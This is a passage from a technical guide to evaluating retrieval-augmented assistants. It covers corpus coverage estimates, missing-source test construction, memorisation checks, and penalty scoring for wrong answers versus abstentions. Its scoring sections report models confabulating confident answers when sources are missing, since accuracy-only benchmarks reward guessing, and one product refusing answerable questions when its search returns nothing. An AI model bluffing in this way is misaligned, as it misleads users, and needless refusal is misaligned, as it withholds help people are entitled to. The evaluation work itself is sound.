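| Deposits | 30% | 37.5% | 90% |
| Evictions | 20% | 0% | 40% |

True coverage is 82.5%, but the audit reports about 93%. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, give the general formula for this error in search scores, and it works for coverage too:

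$$\text{bias} = \sum_k (\hat{w}_k - w_k)\,\mu_k$$

Here $w_k$ is topic $k$'s share of real questions, $\hat{w}_k$ is its share of the sample, and $\mu_k$ is the score on that topic. Adding more questions about repairs and deposits would not reduce the error. Since builders often don't know the true shares, Klearman and colleagues recommend reporting each topic's score separately.

They also looked for skipped topics in NFCorpus, a medical collection widely used to test search tools. A language model extracted the main concepts from each document, and an algorithm grouped related concepts into 326 clusters. They then assigned each test question to the cluster of the document that answers it. Twenty-six clusters held 17.3% of the documents but received only 1.1% of the questions. The cluster on immune cells had 122 documents and one question. Search results also tended to be worse for clusters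 with few questions. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) found that existing question sets for five business-style collections had no questions for between 31% and 59% of clusters.

Clustering documents cannot reveal a topic that the corpus lacks entirely, because that topic forms no cluster. A builder looking for gaps should therefore also cluster the users' questions, and look for clusters in which few questions have a good passage in the corpus.

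Some types of question will be absent from any sample. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next question belongs to a type nobody has seen yet:

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions sampled and $N_1$ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. To see why, set aside each question in turn and check whether its type appears among the others. It is missing exactly when the type occurred once, so $N_1/n$ is the share of questions that would have been new. If the office sorts 200 questions into types and 18 types occur once, about 9% of future questions will be of a type that the audit never examined. Theorists use the same ratio to bound how often language models err about rare facts.

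In Gupta and colleagues' data, participants' questions led to 870 uses of entries in the list, and 30 entries were each used once, so the estimated chance that the next use would involve a previously unused entry was about 3.4%. This estimate covers only questions the list could answer. To learn about the others, the builder has to sort the unanswered questions into types too. The estimate also depends on how finely the types are divided, and it assumes that future questions will resemble past ones, which could suddenly stop being true if housing law changed.

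### Probing for passages the search did not return

A change of wording alone can cause a retrieval miss. Ren entered the same patient twice, once with "severe nausea" and once with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the clinical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. The first wording retrieved a passage on treatment, and the assistant named specific drugs. The second retrieved a definition and a student exercise, and the assistant answered only that "an antiemetic will be given".

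Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe an automatic way to look for such misses, developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase. It works on a system already in use and needs no labeled answers:

1. The system answers a question as usual, and the audit keeps the answer and the retrieved documents.
2. A language model lists the topics in both. It also records the names, numbers and dates in the question and the answer.
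3. The model writes five new questions about relevant topics that are not yet on the list. Each must contain one of the recorded names, numbers or dates, which keeps it from drifting off the subject.
4. The system's own search tool runs the five questions, returning up to 50 documents for each, and the audit discards those it has already seen.
5. A judge model labels each remaining document as a new topic, a subtopic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. Documents with either of the first two labels count as evidence of a gap.
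6. The loop repeats until it finds nothing new, reaches 50 topics or completes three rounds.

If the answer to a tenant's question about damp covered only repair notices, the loop might generate a follow-up question about council inspections and find a handbook page that the first search had not returned.

The researchers count topics because several documents may repeat the same fact. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about search scores in general: high recall is enough to capture all the information, but it isn't necessary.

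On MuSiQue, a test whose questions need two to four linked passages, Re:CAP found 90.1% of the needed passages while examining 238 documents per question. The top 500 results from a combined keyword and vector search contained 77.2%. Re:CAP had no such advantage on TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection with about 493 relevant documents per question, where it found 22.1% of them and a plain keyword search for 500 documents found 24.1%. But 21.2% of the relevant documents Re:CAP found there were absent from the combined top 500 results of three ordinary searches.

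Three annotators checked 123 of the documents that those ordinary searches had not returned and judged, by majority vote, that 78.9% added information missing from the original answer. The team also audited 200 questions on each of two live systems at the bank, which hold about 123 million and 70 million passages. Annotators found new information in 73.9% of 180 documents that the judge model had marked as filling a gap. That figure measures how often the judge is right when it reports a gap, but not how many gaps it misses.

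The audit found a gap for nearly every live question, so finding a gap does little to identify which answers are poor. The user may also never have needed the extra topic, even if it is relevant. The method is more useful for listing what particular answers left out, or for comparing the search before and after a change.

Auditing one test question costs between $0.59 and $2.05 and takes 250 to 500 model calls, so 300 questions would cost roughly $180 to $615. The live systems had median costs of $1.68 and $1.79, and one long question cost $24.86. Using a smaller model throughout cut the cost by a factor of 4.6 and lowered recall by only half a percentage point on one test. The probes must stay within the user's permissions, or the audit could expose restricted files.

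### Sampling what the search left out

Lawyers who must find every relevant document in a dispute have a simpler check, the elusion test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For an assistant, the equivalent is the proportion of relevant passages among those the search did not return, which a person estimates by labeling a random sample of them.

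Suppose the sample has 300 passages and none is relevant. If the true proportion were $q$, the chance of that result would be $(1-q)^{300}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So at most about 1% of the unretrieved passages are relevant. When a sample of $n$ passages contains no relevant ones, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

The sample has to come from outside the search results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this by comparing two collections with identical search results. Every unretrieved passage is irrelevant in the first and relevant in the second. Someone who labels only the results gets the same labels for both, so those labels can't rule out the second case. The builder must also fix the search settings before looking at the sample.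 If the builder changes the search because of the misses, testing the new version requires a fresh sample.

A search can miss most of the relevant passages even if at most 1% of the passages it doesn't return are relevant. Suppose a search over 10,000 passages returns 100, of which 40 are relevant. One percent of the other 9,900 is 99 passages, so recall could be as low as 40 out of 139, or 29%. The problem grows with the collection. In a corpus the size of Zanzibar's, showing that a search missed fewer than ten relevant passages for one question would take about 16,000 labels, even if none of the labeled passages were relevant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that choosing which passages to label more cleverly can't fundamentally reduce the number of labels needed.

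Legal reviewers often used samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That precision helps little when fewer than 2% of the documents are relevant. Elusion tests therefore work best for broad topics with many relevant passages, such as everything the office holds on repairs, and poorly for single factual questions.

### Comparing independent searches

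Capture-recapture needs far fewer labels. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two searches can play the same role. Suppose a keyword search finds 40 relevant documents and a vector search finds 30, with 24 in common. The vector search found 24 of the keyword search's 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all relevant documents, its 30 imply a total of

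$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

Together the two searches found 46 different documents, so both probably missed about four.

The estimate assumes that a document found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. Real searches tend to find the same easy-to-find documents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the overlap had been 28 for that reason, the formula would give about 43 documents, implying that only one was missing. Pairing a keyword search with a vector search is therefore better than using two vector searches with similar embedding models.

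With more than two searches, an estimator developed by Anne Chao allows some documents to be harder to find than others. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, adapted it for document review. In their worked example, five machine-learning models each picked documents from a set of 2,481, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 review decisions they had found 92 relevant ones, 40 of them by exactly one model and 33 by exactly two. The estimated total is

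$$92 + \frac{40^2}{2 \times 33} \approx 116.$$

When many documents are found only once, many others have probably not been found at all. The estimate of 116 was close to the true total of 120, but its 95% interval ran from 103 to 145. Chao's formula gives a lower bound when some documents are harder to find than others, so a builder should not treat the estimate as a maximum.

### Finding documents nobody collected

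Re:CAP, elusion tests and capture-recapture can find only what is already in the corpus. If the legal-aid office has none of this year's unreported orders, no sample of its passages will contain one, and no two searches will both find one. All three methods could give excellent results even if the assistant couldn't answer the caseworker's question. Joshi and colleagues state that their audit measures retrieval gaps, not corpus gaps.

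Citations can sometimes identify which documents a corpus is missing, whereas labeling real questions can only show that a gap exists. A program extracts every reference from the corpus, merges references to the same document, and matches the results against the list of documents held. The unmatched references are the missing sources, which the builder can rank by how many documents cite each one. If the corpus cites 1,200 different documents and holds 900 of them, it has 75% of the material it cites.

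Sharma and colleagues' system already extracts references from each passage and uses them to link related passages within a collection. A builder looking for gaps would keep the references to documents the collection lacks. There seem to be no published tests of this use, so the resulting list is better for deciding what to acquire than for estimating coverage. The method should work well for statutes that refer to one another, like the South Korean fire rules, but it will work badly for unreported orders, which other documents rarely cite, and for anything newer than the documents in the collection.

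An outside list can reveal missing documents that nobody cites. McAlister found the missing American appeals by comparing the databases with the courts' own totals, and an office could compare its holdings with a court's register in the same way. If an organization numbers its memoranda in sequence, a jump from 14 to 17 shows that the corpus is missing two.

When a caseworker answers a question from a document outside the corpus, the office can also record which document it was and try to add it. Similarly, participants in the internship program drafted answers to one another's questions, administrators checked them, and the list grew from the questions people had asked.

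## Building test questions whose sources are known to be missing

A log of real questions shows where an assistant lacks sources, but it is a poor test of what the assistant does there. Nobody at the legal-aid office can mark an answer about court orders that nobody there has read, and a document that seems to be missing may only be badly indexed. Creating the gap on purpose avoids both problems. The builder takes a question the corpus can answer, removes the answer from the corpus and keeps it for marking. This takes five steps:

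1. Choose an answerable question. A strong model should reach the right answer from the supporting passages alone.
2. Remove those passages.
3. Search the rest of the corpus for any other passage that gives the answer, and remove that too or drop the question.
4. Put the question to the model under test with no passages at all, and set the question aside if the model answers correctly.
5. Keep the untouched twin, which is the same question with its support still in place.

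The first step is to remove questions that a model can't answer correctly even with their source, and this can eliminate many of them. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) uses 7,500 questions about invented events, each written from a single document, and drops 959 because GPT-4o could not produce the expected answer even with that document. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) discarded 42.5% of their questions for a similar reason in *NeoQA*, a test built on invented news. If such questions stay in, a model gets credit for recognizing a gap when the question was faulty.

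The third step matters because documents repeat each other. The first of those two collections has fifteen documents on every event, so after one is deleted, another can easily still contain the answer. A model that finds it and answers correctly would then be marked as confabulating. One search is not enough to rule out surviving copies. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional company and pooled the results of a keyword search, a vector search and an agent that explored the files with shell commands. Three judge models voted on each document, and the researchers discarded any question whose list of supporting documents needed correcting.

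### Checking what the model remembers

A model may still remember an answer that the test builder has removed, as in Demir's legal test. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from three public benchmarks without giving them any documents. The models answered between 31% and 82% correctly, a share the researchers call leakage error. A missing-source test made by deleting documents from these benchmarks would mostly measure whether models obey an instruction to ignore what they know.

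To address this, the researchers replace the people, places and works in the question, answer and documents with others of the same type that a model is unlikely to know. They then ask a model the new question three times without documents and reject it if any reply contains the answer. Three tries catch most facts that the model recalls reliably, but miss many that it recalls only occasionally. If a model recalls a fact in half its attempts, the question passes with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. If it recalls the fact one time in five, the probability is $0.8^3$, or 51%. Yes/no questions are often rejected even when the model doesn't know the answer, since random guessing would be right at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time. It is better to ask for a number, a name or a condition.

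After the replacements, leakage error fell to between 1% and 17%. Some of the remaining error may come from differences between models, because the researchers generated the questions with GPT-4o-mini and tested them on three stronger models. A builder should run the check on the model under test and repeat it whenever that model changes.

The replacements also seem to have made the questions harder. With the correct documents, GPT-5 answered 84% of the original questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several documents, but only 43% of the rewritten ones. GPT-5 could no longer rely on its memory, and the rewriting may also have damaged some questions. The untouched twin shows whether a model can answer a question when it has the source. If it can't, its abstention without the source is weak evidence that it noticed the source was missing.

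### Six ways to create the gap

Suppose the office handbook gives tenants 14 days to send a repair notice, and the test question asks how long they have.

| Construction | Example | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the passage with the deadline and supply the rest | Whether the model notices that part of the evidence is gone | There are fewer passages, which can give the gap away |
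| Substitution | Replace that passage with one on how to draft a notice | Whether the model can tell a related passage from one with the answer | The replacement may match the question's wording less well |
| Question swap | Keep the passage but ask something related that it doesn't answer | Whether the model reads the question closely | The wording of the new question may give it away |
| Leave-one-out | Hide one entry of the whole knowledge base and search as usual | The whole system, including the search | Another entry may repeat the fact |
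| Newer facts | Ask about a rule adopted after both the corpus and the training data end | A real gap in both the corpus and model memory | Later models may have learned the rule |
| Invented documents | Write a fictional handbook and withhold a passage | Behavior when model memory holds no answer | Machine-written text can be predictable |

When an answer depends on several passages, it matters which one the builder removes. One question in *NeoQA* identifies a writer only by the hashtag of her investigative piece and asks what she questioned about a certification program. One article links her to the hashtag, and another reports what she questioned. Glockner and colleagues found that models declined to answer least often when the linking article was missing and the one with the answer remained. In 70% to 91% of their errors on such questions, the models answered as if nothing were missing.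 The models were small and from 2024, but a test that removes only the passage containing the final answer would miss this kind of failure in any model.

Substitution is harder for the model when the replacements come from a search. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) always gives the model five documents, either the correct one and four results from a keyword search, or five search results that don't include the correct one. The search retrieves documents because they share words with the question.

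Facts from after a model's training cut-off come closest to the caseworker's problem, because the model really lacks the information. Thakur and colleagues built their Minecraft questions from such facts and dropped any question containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the subject came after the cut-off. For a model with a June 2026 cut-off, a builder should use facts from July 2026 or later and still run the memory check.

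Invented documents stay useful for longer, but a model may still be able to guess the answers without them. Given no articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of *NeoQA*'s four-option multi-document questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers found no obvious giveaways and suspect that the model benefited because a related model, GPT-4o, had written the questions and options. Generated collections can also be unrealistically uniform. When Sun and colleagues had a model write 100 company documents from a short company profile, a judge model rated more than 40% as very similar to another document in the set. They had to plan the topics in advance to prevent this.

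### Leaving out one entry at a time

For an organization with its own documents, leave-one-out is usually the most practical construction. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes an open-source library that automates it. A language model splits the documents into atomic facts (single statements that make sense on their own) and writes one question and answer for each. Filters then discard questions too similar to others in wording or meaning. For each remaining question, the system searches all the entries except the one that answers it, so the correct response is to abstain.

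The team used the library to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions about Singapore's rules on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. With a basic prompt and no retrieved entries, GPT-4o abstained on 1.8% of them. When told to rely strictly on the supplied context and given five retrieved entries, it abstained on 60.7% and answered the other 130 questions. Based on the published rates, 43 of those answers were at least partly correct and 87 were mostly wrong, so about a quarter of all the questions received a mostly wrong answer.

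The partly or fully correct answers probably come from memory. In an example from the library's documentation, the question is which Apollo mission lasted longest. The model receives five other entries about spaceflight and answers Apollo 17, which is right but appears in none of them. Foo and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, which makes sense for a policy chatbot. For the caseworker's question, where the model cannot have learned the answer, only the 87 wrong answers are a useful comparison. To study that case, a builder would need to remove questions like the Apollo one at step 4.

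The experiment also shows why it helps to keep the correct answer. A version of Gemini with web search judged the answers without seeing the correct ones and rated 59% as factual, although most of the answers were wrong.

Know Or Not's setup is artificial because its filters leave a knowledge base in which each fact appears roughly once, and the model sees short question-and-answer pairs instead of pages. A real handbook states its important rules in several places and surrounds them with exceptions, so the answer often remains after one entry is removed. The surrounding text may also lead the model to guess more than a list of separate facts would.

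### Shortcuts that give the gap away

A model may do well on a missing-source test because the altered examples look different. Chen and colleagues audited six datasets for such shortcuts before using them to test RINSE, their detector for insufficient passages. They compared each example whose passages contain the answer with an altered version of the same example whose passages do not. They then checked how often a crude score, such as the number of passages, was higher for the sufficient version. The result is called pairwise accuracy:

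$$\text{PA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the sufficient side scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the sufficient side scores higher in 70 of 100 pairs and ties in 10, PA is 0.75. A score unrelated to sufficiency gets about 0.5. Because both sides come from the same example, differences between topics can't inflate the result.

No score in the table below involves checking whether the passages answer the question. SQuAD 2.0 and IIRC are public reading tests, and the Wikipedia set uses articles created after July 2026.

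| Shortcut | Dataset | PA | PA with the shortcut controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the question's words found in the passage | SQuAD 2.0 with unrelated questions | 0.993 | 0.573 with unanswerable questions written about the passage |
| Number of passages | IIRC | 0.891 | 0.500 when both sides have the same number |
| Word match of the worst-matching passage | HotpotQA | 0.941 | 0.510 after adding the same 20 passages to both sides |
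| A classifier that reads only the passages | HotpotQA | 0.763 | 0.743 after adding the same 20 passages |
| A classifier that reads only the question | Wikipedia | 0.656 | 0.500 when both sides have the same question |

The first row shows a problem with the easiest way to make unanswerable questions, which is to pair a passage with a question from somewhere else. Counting the words a question shares with its passage then separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly. SQuAD's annotators wrote their unanswerable questions about the passage, and word counting does barely better than chance on those.

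Substitution has a subtler version of the same problem. In HotpotQA, the passage that Chen and colleagues removed typically contained 44.8% of the question's words, counting rare words more heavily, while its replacement contained 4.6%. One passage in the altered set therefore stood out as off topic. Adding the same 20 passages to the original and altered sets hid this, because one of the added passages was usually the worst match for the question in both. The addition barely affected the classifier given only the passages, so that classifier must have been using some other difference in the text.

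A builder can prevent several of these shortcuts by using the same question and the same number of passages on both sides, choosing replacement passages by search, and shuffling the passages so that their order gives no clue to the answer. If the questions have to differ, the builder can train a classifier on their wording alone and drop the ones it predicts most easily. Chen and colleagues did this three times for the Wikipedia set, removing 8% of the groups each time, but the wording still predicted the answer with a score of 0.656.

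Another option is to report results separately for pairs that match on a given shortcut, but this controls for only one shortcut at a time. In 831 of the 832 *NeoQA* pairs with equal numbers of supporting passages, the two sides still differed in total number of passages.

These cues are sometimes useful in practice, because the retrieved passages often match the question less well when a source is missing. But a test full of obvious mismatches is a poor measure of how a system would handle the caseworker's question, for which the search returns five closely related passages. Training on such a test would be worse, because a model could learn to decline whenever it gets few passages and answer whenever it gets many.

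### Generating the questions automatically

Two published generators create missing-source questions from material outside the corpus. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, UAEval4RAG, which writes six kinds of request that a system should not simply answer. Five are vague requests, nonsensical requests, unsafe requests, requests that rest on a false assumption, and requests for something the system can't produce, such as a photo. The sixth kind, out-of-database requests, are missing-source questions for which the test controls only the corpus.

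To write questions whose sources are missing, the program extracts key phrases from the corpus and collects recent news articles about them. A language model turns each article into a question and answer, and another check confirms that the most relevant passages in the corpus do not contain the answer. Three reviewers examined a sample of generated requests from all six categories and judged that 92% fitted their category.

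Out-of-database requests were among the easiest to handle. On two collections, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro responded acceptably to 77% to 97% of them, compared with 17% to 70% of the vague requests. On one collection, a search setup had both the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 88.4%, and the lowest rate of acceptable responses to the six kinds of unanswerable request, 49.0%. A builder who tests only answerable questions could choose that setup without noticing how poorly it handles unanswerable ones.

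*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CRUMQs, a generator designed to produce harder questions. It combines two to six passages, at least one of which comes from a recent news or research article outside the corpus. For some questions, the corpus contains part of the answer but lacks one key fact. The program checks that the ten most relevant corpus passages can't answer each question, and drops questions that don't require combining passages. It produced 3,048 questions over two large collections.

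The researchers compared the CRUMQs with UAEval4RAG questions generated for the same collections. GPT-4o responded acceptably to 67% of the UAEval4RAG questions but only 24% of the CRUMQs. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 48% to 23%, and GPT-5 stayed at 28%. The systems also correctly answered 26% to 39% of the UAEval4RAG questions and 12% to 19% of the CRUMQs, although the corpus supposedly contained none of the answers. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this to model memory, but some answers may also have been in passages outside the top ten. Either way, many of the "unacceptable" responses were not invented, and even questions with recent sources need to be checked to see whether a model can answer them from memory.

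Neither generator suits an internal handbook very well, because questions based on news articles cover different things than caseworkers' questions. But leaving out one part of a longer answer can still work. For example, a question might need both the handbook's notice procedure and a new court fee that the handbook doesn't mention.

### A plan for a 400-page handbook

Suppose the legal-aid office's handbook has 400 pages, which the system has split into about 1,600 passages. The office wants 200 missing-source questions, each paired with a version whose sources are left in place.

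The office should draft about 400 questions. If they fail the first check as often as *NeoQA*'s did, 230 will remain, and the later checks may remove another 30. The office draws passages at random from all chapters, with at most two from a page so that no topic dominates. A model drafts a question from each passage, and a caseworker rewrites it the way colleagues would ask it, without copying the handbook's wording.

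For each question, the office runs keyword and vector searches on the question, the answer and the full statement of the fact. A caseworker checks the top 20 results from each search and marks every passage that gives the answer. Summaries, checklists and overlapping passages will often repeat it. It is better to drop questions whose answer appears in more than about five places, because the searches have probably missed another copy.

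The search tool can exclude the marked passages for that one question and replace them with the next-best matches, so the index does not need to be rebuilt 200 times. The model then receives five passages in both versions, so it cannot use the number of passages to tell them apart, and the substitution is realistic. The office should still compute pairwise accuracy for word overlap on the finished pairs.

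The memory check is needed even though no model has read the handbook, because a model may still guess "14 days", which is a common deadline. The office should set aside questions that can be guessed this way and report them separately.

The size of the test determines how precisely it measures the confabulation rate. If the assistant confabulates on 20 of the 200 missing-source questions, the rate is 10% and the margin of error at 95% confidence is

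$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.042,$$

so the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 860 questions. A very small test can be reassuring for no good reason. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* has 20 questions whose answers are absent from its corpus, and all three systems that Sun and colleagues tested got every one right. Even a perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

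Comparing two versions of the assistant is easier if both answer the same questions. Suppose a new prompt halves the confabulations from 20 to 10. With two separate sets of 200 questions, that difference could just about be chance. With one shared set, the office can focus on the questions whose outcome changed. If 12 improved and 2 got worse, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The office should choose the prompt using questions outside the test set, or the final result will look too good.

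Mislabeled questions can distort the confabulation rate by more than the margin of error. If 16 of the 200 missing-source questions (8%) were still answerable, correct answers to them could be counted as confabulations and add eight points to the measured rate. A caseworker should therefore read every reply counted as a confabulation, which at a 10% rate means only about 20 replies.

Finally, the office should add about 50 questions from its own log that it knows it lacks the sources to answer, such as the one about this year's unreported orders. Every constructed question concerns something that was once in the handbook, and the assistant may behave differently on subjects the handbook never covered. The office has no correct answers to the logged questions, so it can score only whether the assistant abstains.

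## Scoring answers, refusals and inventions

The usual score for the assistant's replies is accuracy, the share of all test questions it answers correctly. Accuracy gives an abstention and a confabulation the same mark, zero, so the office can't use it to measure the difference it built the test to find.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose two assistants know the same 70 answers out of 100. One declines the remaining 30 questions and scores 70%. The other guesses at them, gets three right and scores 73%, but also gives 27 wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to students bluffing in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for mistakes. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such marking, because an abstention scores zero while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Retrieval doesn't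 change this, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Accuracy therefore ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test was not due to knowing less.

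Accuracy can also make a useful fix look harmful. The researchers had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with one point off for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. A developer watching only accuracy would have dropped the fix, and developers do mostly watch accuracy. Of ten influential benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This evidence shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of models' guessing comes from it. The researchers argue separately that training on text produces some errors before anyone runs a benchmark.

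The score also has to cover both the missing-source questions and their untouched twins, or an assistant that declined everything would look perfect.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to take off marks for mistakes. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. If the chance that an answer is right is $p$, the expected score from giving it is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-k) = p - k(1-p).$$

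Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if this is above zero:

$$p > k(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

When the penalty $k$ is 0, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess and the score is plain accuracy. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The 2025 paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses. Here $k$ corresponds to the number of needless reviews considered as bad as one wrong legal citation.

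The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition systems. In the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for a rejection, and the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 80%, the same as with $k = 4$. The system doesn't need an exact estimate of its chance of being right, since it should answer whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

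The rule appears in different units across papers. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and partial credit $t$ for abstaining, where $t = k/(k+1)$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) gives $1 - \tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, a form that also works as a reward in training. All three versions reward the same decisions, but a score of 0.5 means something different in each, so published scores are comparable only after conversion.

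A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile, but the model still needs a decent estimate of its chance of being right and has to act on it. The four leading models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, yet at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero on SimpleQA, worse than if they had declined every question. Small models may not respond to the penalty at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions further, but it lowered them by less than one point. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is taking the penalty for errors into account.

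### Risk and answer rate

A single penalty score assumes that the office has already settled on $k$. If the system gives a confidence with each answer, the office can look at every possible cut-off at once. Selective prediction, the study of systems that are allowed to decline, uses two quantities for this:

$$\text{answer rate} = \frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers given}}$$

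The office sorts the answers from most to least confident, then computes the risk for the top answer, the top two, and so on down the list. Plotting risk against answer rate gives a curve. Suppose five answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk is 0% at answer rates of 20% and 40%, 33% at 60%, 25% at 80%, and 40% when the system answers everything. A good confidence measure keeps the curve low until the answer rate is high.

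The average of those risks, 0.197 here, is called the area under the curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that it estimates how well the system would do if somebody picked the answer rate at random. One confident mistake can dominate it. If the system had been most confident about its first wrong answer, the order would be wrong, right, right, right, wrong, and the area would rise to 0.497. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this and proposes dividing the errors by all questions instead of only those answered. On that measure the two orders score 0.16 and 0.24, a difference more in proportion to the change in order.

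The penalty score is easy to read off the curve. With answer rate $a$ and risk $r$,

$$\text{score} = a(1-r) - k\,a\,r = a\,\bigl(1 - (k+1)\,r\bigr),$$

so a system beats constant refusal only if its risk is below $1/(k+1)$, or 20% when $k = 4$.

Missing sources set a minimum risk at the right-hand end of the risk-coverage curve, where the system answers every question. If a fifth of the questions have no source and can't be guessed, that risk is at least 20%, even if the system never misreads a passage. Curves from tests with different shares of missing-source questions are therefore not comparable. A system that returns no confidence scores has a single point instead of a curve.

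### Three products and 18 missing answers

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, August 2026) applied penalty scoring to three commercial retrieval products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. The researchers took 1,000 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, collected one web document for each and uploaded the full set to each product. For 18 questions, the collected page turned out not to state the answer. The researchers kept these as "canaries", questions that a system relying on its documents should decline. Each product answered every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product. Three judge models from different companies graded the answers without being shown which product had written them, and the majority grade was used.

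The penalty was 4. Any answer to a canary also cost 4, even if it was factually right.

| Product | Accuracy | Accuracy when answering | Canary trials answered | Other trials declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% | about 2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | well under 1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% | about 10% | 0.767 |

The column of other trials declined is calculated from the published counts. It is roughly the whole product's false refusal rate, since the documents contained the answers in those trials. Without documents, GPT-5.4 got 28.6% right and scored −1.933.

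OpenAI's score can be rebuilt from the published figures:

1. The product got 94.8% right and declined 3.3%, so 1.9% of its answers were wrong.
2. The ordinary penalty score is $0.948 - 4 \times 0.019 = 0.872$.
3. It answered 12 canary trials, and six of those answers were factually right. Step 2 gave each of the six +1, but the canary rule gives −4, a difference of 5 points. Over 3,000 trials this takes off $6 \times 5 / 3000 = 0.010$.
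4. The final score is $0.872 - 0.010 = 0.862$.

The three products score within a point of each other when they answer, but they differ more in when they decline. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials. Of CustomGPT.ai's 289 abstentions on questions the documents did answer, 258 came when its search returned nothing to cite. Declining in such cases protects against inventions, but it also means refusing answerable questions when the search misses the answer. OpenAI's product seems to have the best balance, declining most canaries with few false refusals. Citations were little help in spotting errors, since 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers, excluding canaries, came with cited sources.

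All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but their product didn't come first, and they published the logs and the judges' votes so that others can recompute the results. The prompts for OpenAI's and Google's products included an instruction to use the documents and a phrase for declining, while CustomGPT.ai's platform never received the part about declining. That should have worked against the company's product, but it also means that differences in abstention rates partly reflect differences in the prompts. Google's product ran a smaller Flash model with minimal reasoning, because the researchers' quota didn't allow the Pro model.

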